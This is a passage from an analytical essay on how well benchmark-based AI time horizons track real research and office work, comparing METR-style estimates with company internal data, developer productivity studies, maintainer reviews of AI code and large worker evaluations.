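Naam used the OpenAI and Google data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons at 80% success, then divided them by the 80% horizons he drew from the companies' internal data.

| Benchmark-based horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
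| Inferred from the index score of the matching model | 33 times as long | 41 times |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Inferred for the best model on September 1, 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

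OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. METR's logistic curve has two unknowns, so the two success rates for each month determine it if we treat each group of tasks as a single task in the middle of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

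The 16-minute figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so his low figure is not an artifact of his method. But the growth rate depends almost entirely on the chosen success rate. The horizon inside OpenAI doubled every five months at a 50% success rate, faster than METR's original seven-month trend, but hardly changed at 80%. The 50% horizon is better supported, because the 80% horizon comes from extending the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the table.

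In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not include a success rate. On the October curve, agents would finish a task of three working days without help about 17% of the time.

### Whether the comparison is like for like

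One of the three objections Naam lists to his comparison is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. Epoch AI did not design it to predict task length, and a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success is far beyond what METR's older task suite could measure. But the gap does not depend on the index. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that on METR's new test, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's own data.

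Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, whose data Naam used because Anthropic had published nothing as detailed. The objection applies to the 133-fold figure, which compares OpenAI's staff with the best model from any company. It does not apply to the 33-fold figure, which matches the models, or to the 18-fold figure, which uses OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra.

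The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, because the idea is wrong or the data are missing. If a quarter of OpenAI's logged tasks were like this, leaving them out would raise the October 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 58, and the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 4.8. The actual share is unknown, but even a modest number of impossible tasks lowers an 80% horizon severely, since only 20% of attempts can fail.

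Another difference, which may matter more than any of these, is whose working time the estimates measure. METR measures tasks by how long they take a competent newcomer, which in its own check was 5 to 18 times as long as a maintainer needed. OpenAI's September report describes its estimates only as the time a human would take. If they reflect the pace of OpenAI's own researchers, who know the code, converting them to METR's scale shrinks the 33-fold gap to between about two- and sevenfold.

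METR's tasks also come with complete instructions, while a researcher who expects to steer the agent may type one line and correct it later. OpenAI's figures for success without help count that correction the same way as stepping in when the agent is failing.

So the comparison is not like for like, and differences in definition could account for most of the gap. Naam's point still matters, because vague requests and dead ends are part of the job, and anyone forecasting when AI can replace researchers has to allow for them. Lifland had already done so in 2025, when he raised his threshold for a superhuman coder from six months of real work to ten years on METR's scale, a 20-fold allowance.

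A constant gap would also change the forecasts less than its size suggests. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports for METR's new test, the horizon on real work would reach today's benchmark horizon in 18 months. At seven months per doubling, it would take almost three years. The benchmark trend would stop tracking useful work only if the gap kept widening, and the evidence for that comes from the 80% horizons, which are less reliable.

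Epoch AI tested the link between its index and useful work more directly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models, including the two at the top of the index, tried tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. That standard is one employer's, and because every model failed, the results don't show how fast models are approaching it.

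### Developers with and without AI

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects that most of them had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Beforehand the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

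The slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, because the developers used tools from early 2025 and knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from an assistant. Their mistaken belief that the tools had sped them up remains more relevant, because forecasts of automated research still draw on surveys in which staff estimate their own speedup. The trial gives no reason to think that such estimates are always too high by the same amount, so forecasters can't correct them by subtracting a fixed error.

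METR then started a larger study to see how the effect was changing. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, explains why the study could not produce a reliable answer. Many developers had become so used to AI that they were unwilling to work without it, as a control group must. They had also changed how they worked, and time per task is a much less meaningful measure when someone runs several agents at once.

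Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% overall. If the developer keeps the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, to avoid having to do any of them without AI, the study will find no effect.

In the study's raw estimates, developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both error ranges included zero. The AI Futures Project used these estimates for the 1.2 and 1.04 in its uplift forecast. Bowley objected to posts that presented the 18% as a finding. METR has since looked at other methods, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

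For its November report, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents, instead of asking researchers how much faster the agents made them. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power.

The answer about team size implies an uplift of about 1.7, because if 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, each person does 1/0.6 times as much with agents. The answer about computing power implies an uplift of about 1.3, using Greenblatt's exponents for labour and compute. Both are far below the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported and the figure of about 10 that Cotra calculated.

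The questions were hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, which would make the implied uplift too low. The actual uplift may also differ between OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, two ways of asking researchers about the same kind of tool gave answers that differed sevenfold, so the value of uplift is very poorly known. Measures of activity don't settle the question either. By October, agents at OpenAI were running for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, but running time doesn't measure the quality of the result.

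### Code that passes and code that people accept

METR has also compared automatic scoring with the judgment of software maintainers. In August 2025 it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from projects like those in the developer trial. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but reviewers found that none of it was ready to use without changes. Common problems were missing documentation, inadequate testing and untidy code.

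A larger comparison followed in March 2026. Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, reviewed 296 changes written by AI models. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark.

Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR had them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of those, and the estimate of about half adjusts for this. Unlike human contributors, the AI models had no chance to respond to comments, so some of the rejected code might have been accepted after a revision or two.

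This matters for any metric defined by a success rate. Suppose maintainers reject half of all passing code, however long the task. A model would then have to pass the tests on every task to get half its work accepted, so any model that sometimes failed would have no 50% time horizon for accepted code. In practice, the rejection rate probably varies with task length and falls as models improve. But a forecaster who treats a 50% horizon as a measure of work that a company can use is assuming that the rejection rate is close to zero.

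### Sixty thousand evaluations by workers

The studies discussed so far all concern software and AI research. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied office work more broadly. They started with the US Department of Labor's list of job tasks and used GPT-4 to pick those where a language model could save at least 10% of the time. For 6,648 of these, they prepared up to two written examples and gave each example to five of 41 models. Workers with experience in the job made more than 60,000 evaluations, rating each answer from 1 to 9 by how they thought a manager would view it. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits.

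Models reached 7 or better 60% of the time, matched an average worker 49.7% of the time and beat one 27% of the time. Success hardly depended on how long the task would take a person. The fitted line is

*log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)*

The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. In about half of the job families, such as management or legal work, task length made no statistically significant difference.

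A line this flat makes the time horizon meaningless. The formula gives the 41 models together a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of about three seconds. The table compares the three sets of data.

| Data | Fall in success when a task doubles in length, starting from 50% | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original suite | 13 to 17 points | 4 to 6 |
| OpenAI's internal tasks, October 2026 | 11 points | 8 |
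| Worker evaluations | 2 points | over 100,000 |

Mertens and colleagues suggest one reason for the difference. In their model, the slope reflects how many steps of a task depend on earlier ones. An early error in a long debugging job can ruin everything after it, whereas the sections of a long report may be nearly independent.

The design probably also flattened the line. The workers estimated the durations themselves, and random errors in those estimates weaken the measured link between duration and success. They also judged written answers without having to rely on them. Faults that appear only in use, like those the software maintainers worried about, would be easier to miss in long work than in short work.

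The flat line also changes what a doubling time means. Mertens and colleagues found that the task length models can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates, while the failure rate took between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve. Both figures describe the same progress. Success rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and because doubling task length lowers success by only two points, each year's gain counts as four or five doublings. Readers would expect explosive growth from the doubling time alone and slow change from the failure rate alone.

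The failure rate is the more useful of the two for jobs, because employers need to know how often the work will be wrong. If the trend continues, by 2030 the best models will complete most of these tasks to a barely sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time, and will beat an average worker 78% to 91% of the time. Mertens and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds, since growth in compute and progress in algorithms may slow. Their data end in the third quarter of 2025, before the models that METR found were improving faster, so the bounds may not hold.

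They call this pattern a rising tide, rather than a wave that crashes over one group of tasks at a time. If they are right, a typical office job doesn't suddenly become automatable at any particular task length, and a forecast that depends on reaching a threshold horizon would miss most of the change. AI research may be closer to the crashing wave, since the slope for OpenAI's internal tasks is much closer to METR's than to the workers'.

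### Two readings of the gap

Researchers disagree about whether the gap between benchmarks and real work will last. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that AI is improving faster on tasks with checkable results than on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to improve rapidly, but think that changes in people and organisations will determine how soon AI affects society.

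The training method gives them a reason to expect the gap to persist. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, and is hard to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, whose results may take months to arrive. This would explain why Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics.

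Some evidence supports the organisational part too. Bowley cites a report by the software company CircleCI that programmers were producing code faster, but less of it reached users and systems became less stable. He thinks teams with good engineering practices benefit and that most teams lack them.

Organisational limits slow work less inside an AI company. In August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure computers after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week the computing power used for training and experiments on Astra fell by 59%, but staff moved work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the total barely fell.

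Erdil (2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from AI's present weaknesses in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI. He accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do a little, but thinks it has a poor record for tasks that AI cannot yet do at all. He expects most of the economic gains to come from this second group.

Erdil's examples are forecasts that assumed AI would stay as it was. An influential 2013 study by Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could only do what programmers had written out as explicit rules, and deep learning proved this wrong within a decade. In 2016 Andrew Ng listed what AI could and could not do, and left out programming, mathematics and answering questions. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks exposed to AI (20%) by the share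 of those worth automating (23%) and then by the savings on each task. Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for a slightly better chatbot, but that Acemoglu was wrong to assume AI would not go beyond that.

Erdil's alternative resembles Cotra's lifetime anchor. He took the brain as proof that 10^24 FLOP of training is enough for human-level ability, given a good enough learning algorithm. Companies already had that much computation, so only the algorithm was missing. He assumed that the computation needed to find one was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what people had already used, at most about 10^30 FLOP, and an upper limit of 10^45. A thousandfold increase in the computation used by 2030 would cover three of those 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then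 said the true probability should be significantly higher, because more training can make up for a worse algorithm.

That number depends largely on the ceiling. If the ceiling is Cotra's 10^41 FLOP for the whole of evolution, the chance before halving is 27%. So Erdil's method predicts dates no more reliably than extrapolation does. It has done better at predicting the order in which AI gains abilities. Contrary to the usual view, he expected AI to master scientific reasoning early, because people have no especially efficient way of doing it. AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

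That success fits Kapoor and colleagues' account equally well, though, because mathematical proofs can be checked. The two positions differ on judgment, and there is little evidence about that. METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed tests useful, although newer models came closer to their standard than models from a year earlier. Staff whom OpenAI interviewed for its November report criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

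OpenAI's September figures show that agents' output grew in every category of research work between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of it. Kapoor and colleagues can cite that small share as evidence that AI is not yet doing this kind of open-ended work. On Erdil's argument, a share near zero gives almost no information about when it will rise.
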